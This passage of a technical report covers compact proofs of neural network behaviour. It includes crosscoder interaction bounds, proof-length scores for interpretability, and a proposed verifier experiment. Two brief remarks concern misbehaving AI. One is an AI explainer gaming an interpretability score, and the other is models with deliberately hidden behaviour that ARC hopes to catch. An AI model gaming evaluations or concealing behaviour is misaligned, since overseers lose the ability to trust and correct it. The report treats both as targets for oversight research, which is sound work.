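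On two harder theorems, the pattern covered only part of the region, matching 5,276 of 7,618 training inputs for one and 256 of 441 for the other. Gopinath and colleagues took the training inputs that did match, made cases from their activation patterns up to layer 5, and handled the remaining inputs separately. This is the same fix as making one case per observed set, but with neurons instead of latents. Gopinath and colleagues left patterns based on linear combinations of neurons, which would include SAE latents, to future work.

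A later version of the tool allows thresholds other than zero. In *Prophecy*, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) applied it to a classifier of handwritten digits. One learned rule for the digit 5 sets thresholds on the neurons in a layer of ten. All the held-out images that satisfied the rule were correctly classified 5s, but the rule matched only 78% of the held-out 5s that were correctly classified, so a full case split would need other cases for the rest.

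The verifier Marabou proved this rule in 15 seconds, but only for inputs where every pixel and every neuron in the layer stays within the range of values found among the training images that satisfied the rule. The proof does not cover an image that satisfies the rule but has one pixel outside its range. A rule for the digit 2, based only on neuron phases, was harder to prove. In 20 minutes, Marabou ruled out confusion with six of the other digits and ran out of time on the remaining three.

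## A proof built from crosscoder features

The proofs that used learned neuron patterns sorted inputs into cases and bounded each case separately. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a different kind of proof, which uses learned latents to show that a language model has a low average loss on a fixed dataset. The prover works out each latent's effect on each layer separately, then accounts for how the active latents interact. An input with 20 active latents therefore draws on 20 separate calculations instead of belonging to a single case, and the errors in those calculations add up.

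### From stored latents to a bound on the loss

Before the proof starts, someone has to run the model on every data point, pass the recorded activations through the crosscoder's encoder, and store the resulting vector of latent strengths, z. Gross told Filan that this takes an extremely large amount of computation. But this step and the crosscoder's training are both part of finding the proof, so they don't add to its length.

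To check the proof, the prover takes three steps for each data point:

1. Rebuild the starting activations from z and confirm that they are within a small distance ε₀ of the real ones.
2. Rebuild the last layer's activations from z and calculate the loss as if the model had produced them.
3. Bound the distance between the rebuilt last layer and the real one.

Let aₗ be the model's real activations at layer l, Dₗz the rebuilt ones, and N the last layer. *Interactions between crosscoder features* works with a simplified model in which the loss is the distance between the last layer's activations and a target vector y. By the triangle inequality, a direct route is never longer than a detour, so

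‖a_N − y‖ ≤ ‖a_N − D_N z‖ + ‖D_N z − y‖.

The prover can calculate ‖D_N z − y‖ without running the model. The hard part is showing that the real last layer is close to the rebuilt one. If ‖D_N z − y‖ is 0.4 for some data point and the prover shows that the two layers are within 0.1 of each other, the model's loss there is at most 0.5.

### How the error grows from layer to layer

Let fₗ be the function that turns the activations at layer l − 1 into those at layer l. Running this layer on the rebuilt activations gives fₗ(Dₗ₋₁z), which serves as a stop on the way from the real activations to the rebuilt ones:

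‖aₗ − Dₗz‖ ≤ ‖fₗ(aₗ₋₁) − fₗ(Dₗ₋₁z)‖ + ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁z) − Dₗz‖.

The expression ‖fₗ(aₗ₋₁) − fₗ(Dₗ₋₁z)‖ compares the same layer's outputs on two nearby inputs. The layer's Lipschitz constant K is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, so this expression is at most K times the error at the previous layer. The remaining expression, ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁z) − Dₗz‖, is the feature transition error. It measures how far the layer takes the old reconstruction from the new one. Together they give the recursion

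new error ≤ K × old error + feature transition error.

Repeated multiplication by K can make the bound too loose to be useful, even if every reconstruction is good. If the starting error is 0.1, K is 2 and the transitions add no error, the bound doubles at every layer and reaches 0.1 × 2¹² = 409.6 after twelve layers. A transition error of 0.1 at each layer raises it to 819.1. With the same errors and K = 1.1, the bound after twelve layers is only about 2.5.

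Residual connections make a small K difficult to prove. A sublayer adds its output to its input, so if an MLP can stretch distances by up to a factor of L, the simplest bound for the sum is K = 1 + L. Even an MLP that preserves distances gives K = 2. Dot-product attention has no finite K that holds for all activations, because its scores multiply activations together, so the prover would first have to bound the activations. Real errors may shrink or cancel from one layer to the next, but the recursion includes only their size, not their direction.

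### Why separate autoencoders are not enough

A crosscoder uses the same z at every layer, so each latent's direction is known both before and after a layer. The prover can therefore check how the layer transforms that latent without using any data.

Separate SAEs give each layer its own list of latents, so latent 12 in one layer may be unrelated to latent 12 in the next. The prover could store a vector for every layer, but it would still have to show that each vector leads to the next. Running the layer on every data point would show this, but the proof is meant to avoid that computation. The alternative is a rule that predicts the later latents from the earlier ones, which interpretability researchers call a circuit. Between two SAEs with 1,536 latents each, such a rule would have to cover about 2.4 million possible connections.

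### Errors from single latents and from combinations

Even with a crosscoder, calculating the transition error separately for each data point would save nothing, because the prover would have to run every layer on every reconstruction. The proof therefore needs a description of the layer that works latent by latent. For each latent i, let gᵢ(zᵢ) be its predicted contribution to the layer's output at strength zᵢ, whatever else is active. If dₗᵢ is the latent's direction after the layer, then

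‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁z) − Dₗz‖ ≤ ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁z) − Σᵢ gᵢ(zᵢ)‖ + Σᵢ ‖gᵢ(zᵢ) − zᵢdₗᵢ‖.

Each error in the last sum depends only on zᵢ, so the prover can compute it once as a function of zᵢ and then look it up for every data point. The other term, ‖fₗ(Dₗ₋₁z) − Σᵢ gᵢ(zᵢ)‖, is the interaction error. It would be zero if the latents' effects on the layer added up, which is known as the linear interaction assumption.

A layer that computes something new breaks this assumption. Suppose a neuron calculates ReLU(r + c − 1), where r is 1 for red objects, c is 1 for cubes, and both are otherwise 0, so it outputs 1 for a red cube and 0 for anything else. Suppose the crosscoder also has a "red cube" latent with no direction before this layer and a direction of length 1 after it. The crosscoder can then reconstruct the activations perfectly before and after the layer, with zero transition error. But neither "red" nor "cube"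 produces the output alone, so the interaction error is 1. Nothing before the layer corresponds to the "red cube" latent, which adds a single-latent error of 1. The split therefore gives a bound of 2, although the true error is 0.

To remove this error, the proof would need to include another circuit, the one through which red and cube together produce "red cube". *Interactions between crosscoder features* accepts this limit and uses the size of the error terms to measure how much the crosscoder leaves for circuits to explain.

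### The bound for one neuron

For MLP layers, the paper gives an explicit bound on the interaction error. At each neuron, it picks a dominant latent, the one with the largest effect on the neuron's input, and ignores all the others. Let t be the dominant latent's contribution and r the sum of the rest. Then

|ReLU(t + r) − ReLU(t)| ≤ |r|.

Changing a ReLU's input from t to t + r changes its output by at most |r|, because the slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1. If t and t + r are both positive, the output changes by exactly |r|. If both are negative, it doesn't change. If they have opposite signs, only the part of the move above zero changes the output. The paper's derivation uses the cruder fact that ReLU(x) never exceeds |x|, but the slope argument gives the same bound and makes clear that it covers errors in both directions.

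Suppose three latents contribute 3, −1 and 0.5 to a neuron with no bias. The neuron outputs ReLU(2.5) = 2.5. Keeping only the dominant latent gives 3, an error of 0.5. The other two contributions sum to r = −0.5, so the inequality holds with equality, but using r would require adding up the contributions at every neuron for every data point. The prover instead bounds the size of each contribution separately, ignoring its sign, and allows an error of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

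This looseness accumulates across neurons in the same way as the structureless noise in the max-of-four network. For 1,000 such neurons whose output weights have length 0.1 and point in unrelated directions, the real errors partly cancel and typically combine to about 1.6, but the bound has to cover the worst case, which is 1,000 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 150.

The interaction metric measures how much each latent adds to this bound. If latent i is dominant at neuron k, the metric for latent j is

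I(i, j) = (‖wₖ‖ / S) × |zⱼcₖⱼ|,

where cₖⱼ is the input that latent j gives the neuron per unit of strength, wₖ is the neuron's vector of output weights, and S is the average size of the residual stream after the layer. Dividing by S makes layers easier to compare.

The metric can be positive even when latents do not interact. If two latents contribute 3 and 0.5 to a neuron with no bias, the output is 3.5, exactly the sum of what each would produce alone. The metric still counts the 0.5 because the approximation discards every latent except the dominant one. A high value therefore means this particular proof has a large error, which may or may not come from a real interaction.

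### Why the proof uses pairs

Gross estimated that bounding the interactions takes as much computation as n² forward passes (runs of the network), where n is the number of latents. Running the model on the whole dataset takes one pass per data point, and for a language model each token counts as a data point. Bounding the interactions therefore takes less computation only if the dataset has more than n² tokens.

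| Latents | Passes for pairs | Passes for triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 2.4 million | 3.6 billion |
| 1 million | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |
| 16 million | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

The smallest crosscoder in the table is the main one in *Interactions between crosscoder features*, which was trained on 2.1 million stories. If a story averages 200 tokens, the training set has 420 million tokens, about 180 times the number of passes needed for pairs. For a crosscoder with a million latents, the dataset would need more than a trillion tokens to exceed the number of passes.

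The proof also requires some computation for each token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, turning 768 rebuilt activations into output scores takes about 38 million multiplications, more than the roughly 28 million in four standard transformer blocks of that width. The prover can avoid most of this by calculating each latent's effect on every output score once. With 20 active latents, each token then takes about a million multiplications.

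The prover could skip the pairs and add up an error for each latent separately, which would take only about 1,536 passes. Gross expects this to give terrible bounds, because the prover needs the pairwise comparisons to find the strongest latent at a neuron and count only the rest as error. Without them, it would have to treat every active latent as an error on all the others. With 100 active latents, each would have 99 error terms, all as large as if those latents were the strongest.

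Pairs of latents may still not be enough. Suppose three latents each contribute 1 to a neuron with a bias of −2. The neuron outputs 1 when all three are active and 0 when only one or two are, so the effect doesn't show up in any pair. The pairwise bound is still sound, since it allows an error of 2 and the true error is 1, but only a calculation with all three latents is exact. Gross regards pairs as a sensible default and suggests using the metric to find where triples or quadruples are needed.

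*Interactions between crosscoder features* also shows how to keep several dominant latents at a neuron. In the example with contributions of 3, −1 and 0.5, the two largest interact by

ReLU(3 − 1) − ReLU(3) − ReLU(−1) = 2 − 3 − 0 = −1.

Adding this correction to their separate outputs gives 2, and the bound on the remaining error falls from 1.5 to 0.5. The paper proposes making this correction only for the few largest latents, because the computation needed for an exact calculation over all the active ones grows exponentially with their number.

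### Training a crosscoder to have fewer interactions

Changing the crosscoder can also tighten the bound. The paper adds a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to the average size of all non-dominant contributions to the neurons, with its strength set by λ. The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, the small story-writing model described earlier, and each crosscoder took less than three hours to train on one GPU.

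In the table, the dominant latent's share is the absolute value of its contribution to a neuron divided by the sum of the absolute values of all contributions to that neuron. The middle column is calculated from this share.

| Dominant latent's share | All other latents, relative to the dominant one | Increase in reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | 2.3 times | None |
| 60% | 0.67 times | Almost none |
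| 80% (λ = 1,000) | 0.25 times | 20% |
| 92% (λ = 2,000) | 0.09 times | 25% |

Without the penalty, the contributions that the proof treats as error are more than twice as large as the one it keeps. The penalty can reduce them to about a tenth of the dominant contribution. The tradeoff looked similar for Pythia language models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

The dominant latents also became more important to the model's behaviour. With λ at 200, keeping only the dominant latent at each neuron in the second layer preserved 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% without the penalty. Loss recovered, also called fidelity, is the reconstruction score from the previous section, where 1 is perfect.

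Reconstruction loss understates the damage from stronger penalties. At λ = 1,000, it was only 20% higher than without the penalty, but the second layer's fidelity was halved. The latents stayed almost as interpretable. When a language model used written descriptions to predict which tokens would activate a latent, it correctly identified 88% of activating tokens and 92% of the others, compared with 90% and 91% without the penalty.

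These shares probably make the proof look tighter than it is. The proof assigns each neuron to one latent in advance, because gᵢ must depend only on zᵢ, but the experiments pick the dominant latent separately for each token. If latent A drives a neuron on some tokens and latent B drives it on others, the experimental error can be zero for both groups, while a proof that assigns the neuron to A must count all of B's contribution as error. This could happen often, because with 20 of 1,536 latents active per token, an average latent is active on 1.3% of tokens. According to the paper, it should be possible to extend the proof to let the dominant latent vary, because patterns of dominance are strongly correlated across inputs.

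Some networks also seem to need more than one latent per neuron. In the modular addition network, each neuron combines at least a sine and a cosine. The reconstruction loss rose sharply when the penalty pushed the dominant share above 60%.

A prover might start with the strongest interactions. In the crosscoder with λ = 1,000, the top pair was the latents for "liked" and "loved", which have nearly the same direction. Merging them might remove the interaction. Without the penalty, the eight strongest pairs all involved the same latent for conflict and plot twists. A prover could split the inputs on whether that latent is active and use the simple bound where it isn't, though the paper didn't test this.

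### What is missing from a proof of the whole model

*Interactions between crosscoder features* describes the bound as non-vacuous within a single MLP layer but says one is unlikely for the whole model. Its evidence for the single-layer claim is the experiment with different penalties, which reports average interactions and reconstruction losses. The paper doesn't calculate a guaranteed loss for the model.

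Part of the problem is the crosscoder itself, whose average fidelity falls to 0.13 in the last layer. Each layer's score is relative to the damage from removing that layer's features, so the scores can't be used to compare absolute losses between layers. But the proof starts by calculating the loss from the reconstructed last layer, so if that reconstruction is poor, the guarantee is weak even if the prover can bound the remaining error exactly.

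Attention is only partly worked out. The suggested approach subtracts the average activation at each position and trains the crosscoder on what is left. An attention score then splits into four parts, depending on whether the query and the key come from the average or from the particular text. The part in which both come from the text is a sum over pairs of latents, one at each position:

Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ qᵢⱼ,

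where z and z′ are the latent strengths at the query and key positions. The prover can calculate every coefficient qᵢⱼ in advance, so with 20 active latents at each position, a score needs only 400 terms. In an example text, one pair had a much stronger coefficient than any other, which suggests that a short list of pairs might be enough. The prover would still have to bound the softmax and the information that attention moves between tokens.

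Layer normalisation has no bound yet. It divides an activation vector by a measure of the vector's spread, so making one latent stronger can shrink the contributions of all the others. The paper suggests avoiding the problem by training networks without layer normalisation.

It also suggests tightening the bounds by clustering input tokens or splitting the error differently, though this would probably lengthen the proof. Clustering would reintroduce case splits. If each neuron has the same dominant latent throughout a cluster, the prover can assign neurons to latents separately for each cluster. This would handle neurons whose dominant latent varies between tokens, but each extra cluster could require another set of calculations.

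### Other measures of interaction between latents

Several recent studies measure interactions without trying to build a proof. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) removes random subsets of the 16 strongest SAE latents on a prompt and records how a chosen behaviour changes. It then predicts the behaviour by adding up an effect for each remaining latent, and measures interaction by the share of the variation that the best such sum leaves unexplained. For example, if a behaviour is 1 when both of two latents remain and 0 otherwise, the best sum predicts −¼, ¼ or ¾ for zero, one or two remaining latents, which leaves a third of the variation unexplained.

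The tests covered six behaviours in each of three language models. In many cases the SAE latents left only a small share unexplained, including about 2% for subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B. Other directions spanning the same space left about 12% unexplained in that case, and they did worse than the SAE latents in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Adding pairs to the prediction improved the ranking of unseen subsets in all 18 combinations and raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

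The gain from including pairs was larger when Ma and colleagues added 16 SAE directions to a model to steer its answers to exam questions. Single effects alone gave a rank correlation of 0.59, and including pairs raised it to 0.78, which left 39% of the variation unexplained. These results support including pairs by default, but they describe averages. Sixteen latents have 65,536 subsets, so even if only 2% of the variation were unexplained, the prediction for a single subset could be off by 36 standard deviations. A worst-case proof about removing latents would have to cover that subset.

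An SAE that reconstructs better may not have fewer interactions between its features. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same place in a model and found that reconstruction error barely predicted how far the subset chosen by the additive model fell short of the best subset. A prover would therefore have to check both an SAE's reconstruction error and its feature interactions.

How often two latents occur together may also be a poor guide to which pairs matter. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou et al., 2026) added terms for pairs and triples of latents to an SAE's decoder. The learned pair weights had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the latents occurred together, while an ordinary measure of how latents vary together had a correlation of 0.82 with that frequency. The pair weights can't replace the interaction bound, because they describe how latents combine to form an activation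 but not how the next layer responds to it.

Interactions can also make a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports tests that removed SAE latents from a biological model, one at a time and in pairs. For all 20 pairs, removing both latents had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. That sum would have been a safe upper bound for those pairs, but 20 examples can't establish this for every pair.

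Simplifying the connections between SAEs at different layers could supply the circuit that a proof from separate SAEs lacks. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, with a penalty on how strongly the output latents depend on the input latents. When they lowered one input latent by 1 in Pythia-410m, a large change given a typical strength of 2.5, the local slope almost exactly predicted the change in the output latent for 97.7% of 10 million sampled pairs of latents.

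This is encouraging for the functions gᵢ, which would be easy to bound if they were nearly straight lines. It is weaker evidence about interactions, because Farnik and colleagues changed one latent at a time. For example, the product xy is linear in each variable. At x = y = 1, lowering either variable to 0 lowers the product by 1, which matches its slope. Lowering both also lowers the product by 1, although the slopes add up to 2. A proof would also have to cover the other 2.3% of pairs, about 230,000 in their sample.

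Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, measured how many connections between two SAEs are needed to preserve a model's output. They ranked the connections by importance, cut the weakest and recorded how much the output changed. They also introduced Staircase SAEs, in which each layer reuses all the earlier layers' latents and adds some of its own. Across the blocks of a toy transformer, these improved the score, adjusted for the number of possible connections, by 63% over ordinary TopK SAEs. But Staircase SAEs have more possible connections, and without the adjustment they did worse than ordinary SAEs across the feedforward blocks of three of the four layers. The unadjusted score matters more for a proof, because the prover has to bound every connection that the explanation uses.

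## Scoring an explanation by the proof effort it saves

Recovered loss, dominance shares and connection counts each measure one aspect of a set of features. Gross proposes judging a whole explanation by how much it shortens a proof about the network. He told Filan that the work on compact proofs began as an attempt to get guarantees, but became a way of grading interpretability because guarantees for large models are so hard to get. He wanted a grade that an AI system writing explanations couldn't easily game. A language model can label every neuron in another model, but it is hard to tell how much the labels explain. If the language model had to write a proof, people could judge its explanation by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound.

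### The brute-force line

A prover can establish a lower bound on a model's accuracy without understanding the model, by running it on some of the inputs. If there are a million equally likely inputs and the prover finds 20,000 that the model gets right, its accuracy is at least 2%, even if every other answer is wrong. Running the model on a fraction p of the inputs can therefore prove a lower bound no higher than p. The prover can pick inputs that the model gets right, so the bound rises linearly with p until it reaches the true accuracy.

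The score divides the computation that brute force needs by the computation that the proof needs for the same accuracy bound. Suppose an explanation leads to a proof of 60% accuracy that takes 2% of the computation of a full run. Brute force would need 60% of a full run for the same guarantee, so the explanation reduces the computation by a factor of 60/2 = 30.

This factor can favour weak guarantees. Among the max-of-four proofs of Gross and colleagues, the one that guarantees 95.31% accuracy saves a factor of about 4 million, while the one that guarantees 70.2% saves about 47 million. Another guarantees only 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, and still saves a factor of more than 200. A fair comparison between two explanations therefore has to hold either the accuracy bound or the proof length constant.

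### Comparing whole curves

One explanation can lead to many proofs, ranging from short ones with loose bounds to long ones with tight bounds. Gross and colleagues divide each proof's bound by the model's true accuracy and plot the result against the computation the proof requires. The tightest bounds at each level of computation form a curve, and a better explanation should give a higher curve.

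Filan suggested measuring the area between this curve and the brute-force line. For example, suppose the model is always right and the proof of 60% accuracy takes 2% of the brute-force compute. Running the model on the remaining 40% of inputs then raises the guarantee steadily to 100%, at 42% of the brute-force compute. With both axes running from 0 to 1, the area is about 0.40, out of a maximum of 0.50.

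If the first proof were a thousand times shorter, the area would rise only to 0.42. A logarithmic axis for proof length would show the difference clearly but give much more weight to extremely short proofs. Gross thought a large part of the area is probably beyond the reach of any proof. The best curve over all possible proofs would be a fairer ceiling, but nobody has a practical way to find it.

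Gross also suggested looking at how proof length grows with the number of parameters and data points. Running the network on every data point takes computation proportional to the product of the two numbers. He wants proofs whose length is proportional to their sum, which is roughly the work of reading each parameter and data point once. He told Filan that the explanation of modular addition as an integral roughly achieves this for its part of the network.

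The gap between the two is large even for the small story-writing model, which takes about 66 million multiplications per token, roughly one per weight. Its training set has about 420 million tokens by the earlier estimate, so a full run takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, nearly 60 million times the target of about 490 million.

A proof from the crosscoder with 1,536 latents would fall in between. The pairs of latents would take about 7 × 10¹³ multiplications, and the output scores about 4 × 10¹⁴. By this rough estimate, the proof would be nearly 60 times shorter than a full run, if its bound for the whole model were useful. Gross hadn't done the calculation when he spoke to Filan, and conceded that the crosscoder might save nothing.

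### What counts towards the length

A proof's length is the computation needed to check it. Counting pages or symbols would be misleading, because a short proof can require an extremely long calculation. The length excludes the work of finding the proof, such as studying the network or training a dictionary of latents.

Stored latent strengths do count, because the checker has to read them. With 20 active latents per token, the proof stores 20 latent numbers and 20 strengths. That is 40 numbers per token, or about 17 billion for the story dataset. *Interactions between crosscoder features* accepts this because checking the encoder's run would take far more work.

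A prover can't use storage to cheat. For example, if it ran the model on every input beforehand and stored the answers, the checker would have to run the model again to confirm them.

Leaving out search time makes sense when grading an explanation, because a long search doesn't make the explanation worse. It makes less sense when choosing a verification method, because users have to wait for the search. Either the search or the checking can take longer. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* reports that Marabou took an average of 266 seconds per problem on the ACAS Xu networks, while checking its proofs took 66 seconds. On a digit classifier from the CORA benchmark, the search took 1,278 seconds and the checking took 1,633.

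### Three explanations that should score badly

Gross designed the score with some extreme explanations in mind, one of which is the whole network used as an explanation of itself. This explanation is perfectly accurate, but it saves no proof effort because the only way to prove anything with it is to run the network on every input.

Another explanation is that the network computes the maximum. For a network that always gives the right answer, this is a very short and completely accurate description of the outputs. It leaves out how the weights produce those outputs, so the prover still has to run the network on every input.

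A third case is a dictionary with one latent per data point. Each data point activates only its own latent, so the reconstruction is perfect and no latents interact. But the prover has to run every latent through the network, which takes as many passes as the full run. This case matters in practice because Gross expected crosscoder proofs to be vacuous unless there were nearly as many latents as data points. If so, the bounds would be useful only when the proof saved almost no computation.

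### What other scores reward

Other ways of scoring an explanation differ mainly in how they treat the parts it leaves out.

| Score | What it rewards | Parts left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Proof effort | A tight bound that is quick to check | Take their worst possible values |
| Causal scrubbing | Behaviour that survives random replacement | Take values from other inputs |
| Description length | A short message that rebuilds the activations | Add bits to the message |
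| Surprise accounting | Few unexplained coincidences | Have no further structure, by assumption |

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and others published in 2022, tests a claim about which parts of a network produce a behaviour. The researcher replaces the activity of the other parts with their activity on randomly chosen inputs. The claim passes if the behaviour survives. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a stricter version of this test, in which the unexplained parts take whatever values disrupt the behaviour most.

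Suppose the explained part of a network favours the right answer by 3 points. The unexplained part adds a random amount between −4 and 4, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If these amounts follow a bell curve, the network is still right about 99.9% of the time when the unexplained part is randomly replaced. A proof that uses only the range has to allow for −4 on every input, so it can't guarantee the right answer on any of them.

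An explanation that consists of the whole network passes causal scrubbing perfectly, because there is nothing left to replace. Gross told Filan that counting the parts in the explanation doesn't fix this, since someone could describe the network as a single part. Filan suggested measuring how far the description can be compressed, but then "it computes the maximum" would score best. Gross still thinks highly of causal scrubbing, which has shown that some explanations held up less well than the researchers who proposed them thought. He expects a probabilistic version of compact proofs to look much like causal scrubbing, with an added penalty for computation.

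A description-length score for SAEs counts the bits needed to transmit a layer's activations. The message must include which latents are active, their strengths, their directions and the remaining error. Identifying 20 active latents out of 1,536 takes about 150 bits, and sending their strengths at 8 bits each takes another 160. Sending all 768 activations directly at 8 bits each would take 6,144 bits.

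The score must include the bits needed to describe the latents' directions. Otherwise, a dictionary with one latent for each of 420 million tokens would beat the real SAE, because 29 bits are enough to identify the right latent and there is no error to send. Each latent's direction takes another 6,144 bits, so when the directions are counted, this dictionary saves nothing.

Description length also doesn't depend on what the next layer does with the activations, so an SAE can score well even if its latents interact so strongly that a proof is impossible. A larger description also sometimes leads to a shorter calculation. Gross gave the example of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 600 to 700 billion parameters that uses only about 40 billion on each token. Describing all its weights takes a lot of space, but running it on a dataset takes about as much computation as running a much smaller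 model.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the max-of-four work but thinks that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks in the long run. A proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between a network's parts, including interactions that nobody has reason to expect. ARC prefers heuristic explanations, which are best guesses based on the structure found so far and the assumption that there is no more. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate.

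ARC scores such explanations by surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains.

Both parts are measured in bits. The surprise of the explanation is roughly the number of yes-or-no facts it takes from the network. The remaining surprise is larger when the behaviour still seems less likely given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

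| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, the AND and OR gates follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output carries 1 bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR lowers the surprise to about 0.415 bits per output. The pattern of NOT gates hardly helps by itself, because it takes 15 bits to state and saves just over 15. Together, the patterns show that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the other half, which proves that the OR of the two is always TRUE.

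A proof score would give the two middle explanations zero, because they don't guarantee the output for any input. Surprise accounting gives them partial credit for making the outputs more likely. Under surprise accounting, a lookup table also counts as an explanation of memorised facts if no alternative has a lower total.

Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, applied the heuristic approach to the max-of-four model. His estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were, although his explanation roughly follows the proof that guarantees 95.31% accuracy. The estimates can be wrong if the network has structure that nobody has found. ARC therefore hopes to search for explanations while a model trains, partly to catch deliberately hidden behaviour.

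### Correct explanations with useless bounds

An explanation can be right about how a network works and still lead to a vacuous bound, as with the structureless noise in the max-of-four network. Gross told Filan that by the standard of compact proofs, nearly all current interpretability looks "horrible". He compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A full proof would have to describe the growth processes and also show that nothing in the body acts like any known poison. Interpretability research usually does only the equivalent of describing the growth processes.

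Gross replies that failed proofs point to gaps in understanding. Whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he found something he didn't understand. In the modular addition network, for example, the bounds are loose because nobody knows why the errors in the approximate integral cancel so well. But he and his colleagues also suspect that some noise has no short explanation. If so, an explanation could be as good as possible and still score poorly, so a vacuous bound is weak evidence against it.

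Gross and colleagues' second measure, which doesn't depend on the bound, counts how many numbers someone would still need to measure to describe the model's behaviour, assuming that the explanation's structure is right. Without an explanation, the max-of-four network has 2³⁰ of these, one for every combination of input and possible answer. The proof that tests each smaller token leaves about 2¹⁴, and those that merge small tokens leave about 2¹³. A correct explanation can score well on this measure even if its proof fails, but so can a false one, because the count assumes that the structure is right.

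### Savings without understanding

A prover can also save effort through mathematical tricks that reveal little about the network. In the earlier example with a hundred pairs of neurons, replacing intervals with chords proved the bound without any case split. A proof that used both chords and a learned feature would get a large score when measured against brute force, even though the chords alone would account for the savings.

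The max-of-four proofs give a less clear-cut example. The averaging step doubled one guarantee while keeping the amount of computation and the number of unexplained quantities about the same. The step works for any pair of functions, but Gross and colleagues knew where to use it because their explanation showed which quantities barely vary.

Gross told Filan that reasonably short proofs can't exist without understanding. Even if he is right, the score doesn't separate understanding of the network from skill at proving bounds. A better baseline is the best available verifier without the explanation. The explanation's contribution is then the difference it makes for the same network, bounding method and property.

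### Proofs that depend on background pixels

A short proof may also depend on features that mean nothing to people. In *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024) examined proofs that small changes to an image can't change its classification. They called the ranges that a verifier computes for each neuron in the last hidden layer proof features, and developed ProFIt, a method for finding a small set of them that is enough for the proof.

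ProFIt first gives each neuron a priority, which is the size of its weight in the final score multiplied by the largest absolute value in its range. It then works through the neurons:

1. Keep the half with the highest priorities, disconnect the rest and run the verifier again.
2. If the proof still works, discard the disconnected half and repeat with the half that was kept.
3. If the proof fails, keep the top half permanently and search the other half for neurons to add.

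This takes few runs of the verifier because the number of undecided neurons halves each time. To see what the remaining neurons depend on, Banerjee and colleagues mapped how strongly each pixel affects the centre of a neuron's range. The table gives their results for networks that classify handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.02.

| Training method | Neurons in the layer | Average number kept | What the most important neuron depends on |
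|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 1.96 | The digit and parts of the background |
| Adversarial attacks | 1,000 | 6.02 | Less of the background |
| Certified bounds | 100 | 6.16 | Almost no background, but only part of the digit |
| Attacks and bounds combined | 100 | 3.46 | Mostly the digit |

The proofs for the standard network needed the fewest neurons but depended most on the background, so fewer features didn't mean more meaningful ones. The most important neuron was the same across verifiers in more than 95% of cases, so the pattern isn't specific to one verifier. The evidence about meaning is weaker because it comes from looking at maps for selected images. The number of neurons kept also isn't the same as proof length.

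Whether reliance on background pixels counts against the proof-effort score depends on the purpose. Such reliance doesn't make a guarantee less valid. For someone who wants to understand the network, it could be a useful discovery, because it may reflect how the network works. Gross hopes that reading a short proof that a model's outputs look good would reveal whether they look good for the right reasons. But the score doesn't measure how easily a person could read the proof, so readability needs a separate test.

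### A test for learned splits

The following test is this report's proposal, not a published experiment. It would show whether a verifier can finish proofs with less effort by splitting on SAE latents than by splitting on simpler quantities.

1. Choose a ReLU network that current verifiers can partly handle, such as a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Fix the verifier, the bounding method, the hardware and a time limit for each property.
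2. Choose 200 properties before training any SAE. Include groups of related properties, such as the same image with several sizes of perturbation.
3. Train five SAEs on the first hidden layer from different random starting points, using images that don't appear in the properties.
4. Run the verifier on every property with each kind of split in the table.

| Quantity to split on | What the comparison tests |
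|---|---|
| SAE latents | Whether learned features help |
| Neurons | Whether the network's own units do as well |
| Inputs | Whether it helps to split inside the network at all |
| Principal components | Whether sparsity matters, or only capturing most of the variation |
| Random directions | Whether any slanted cut would do |

Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most. If h is the layer's activation vector and a is a direction, every split inside the network has the form

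a · h ≤ t or a · h ≥ t,

where t is a threshold. These two cases cover every activation, whatever the direction means. For SAE latents, a comes from the encoder, so the split uses the latent's score before ReLU or TopK.

All five kinds of split should have the same number of candidates and the same selection rule, such as trying each candidate and comparing the resulting bounds. Neuron splits should be allowed thresholds other than zero, since a single neuron with better thresholds needed only three cases in the example with a hundred pairs. Another run should use the verifier's best existing rule for choosing neurons, because a gain over a weak rule can mostly disappear against a strong one, as it did for lookahead. After ten splits on a branch, every run should switch to splitting on ordinary neuron phases so that it can finish.

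The verifier also has to use each constraint on a · h to narrow the ranges of other neurons. Otherwise, the test would not measure the main advantage of a direction that many neurons share.

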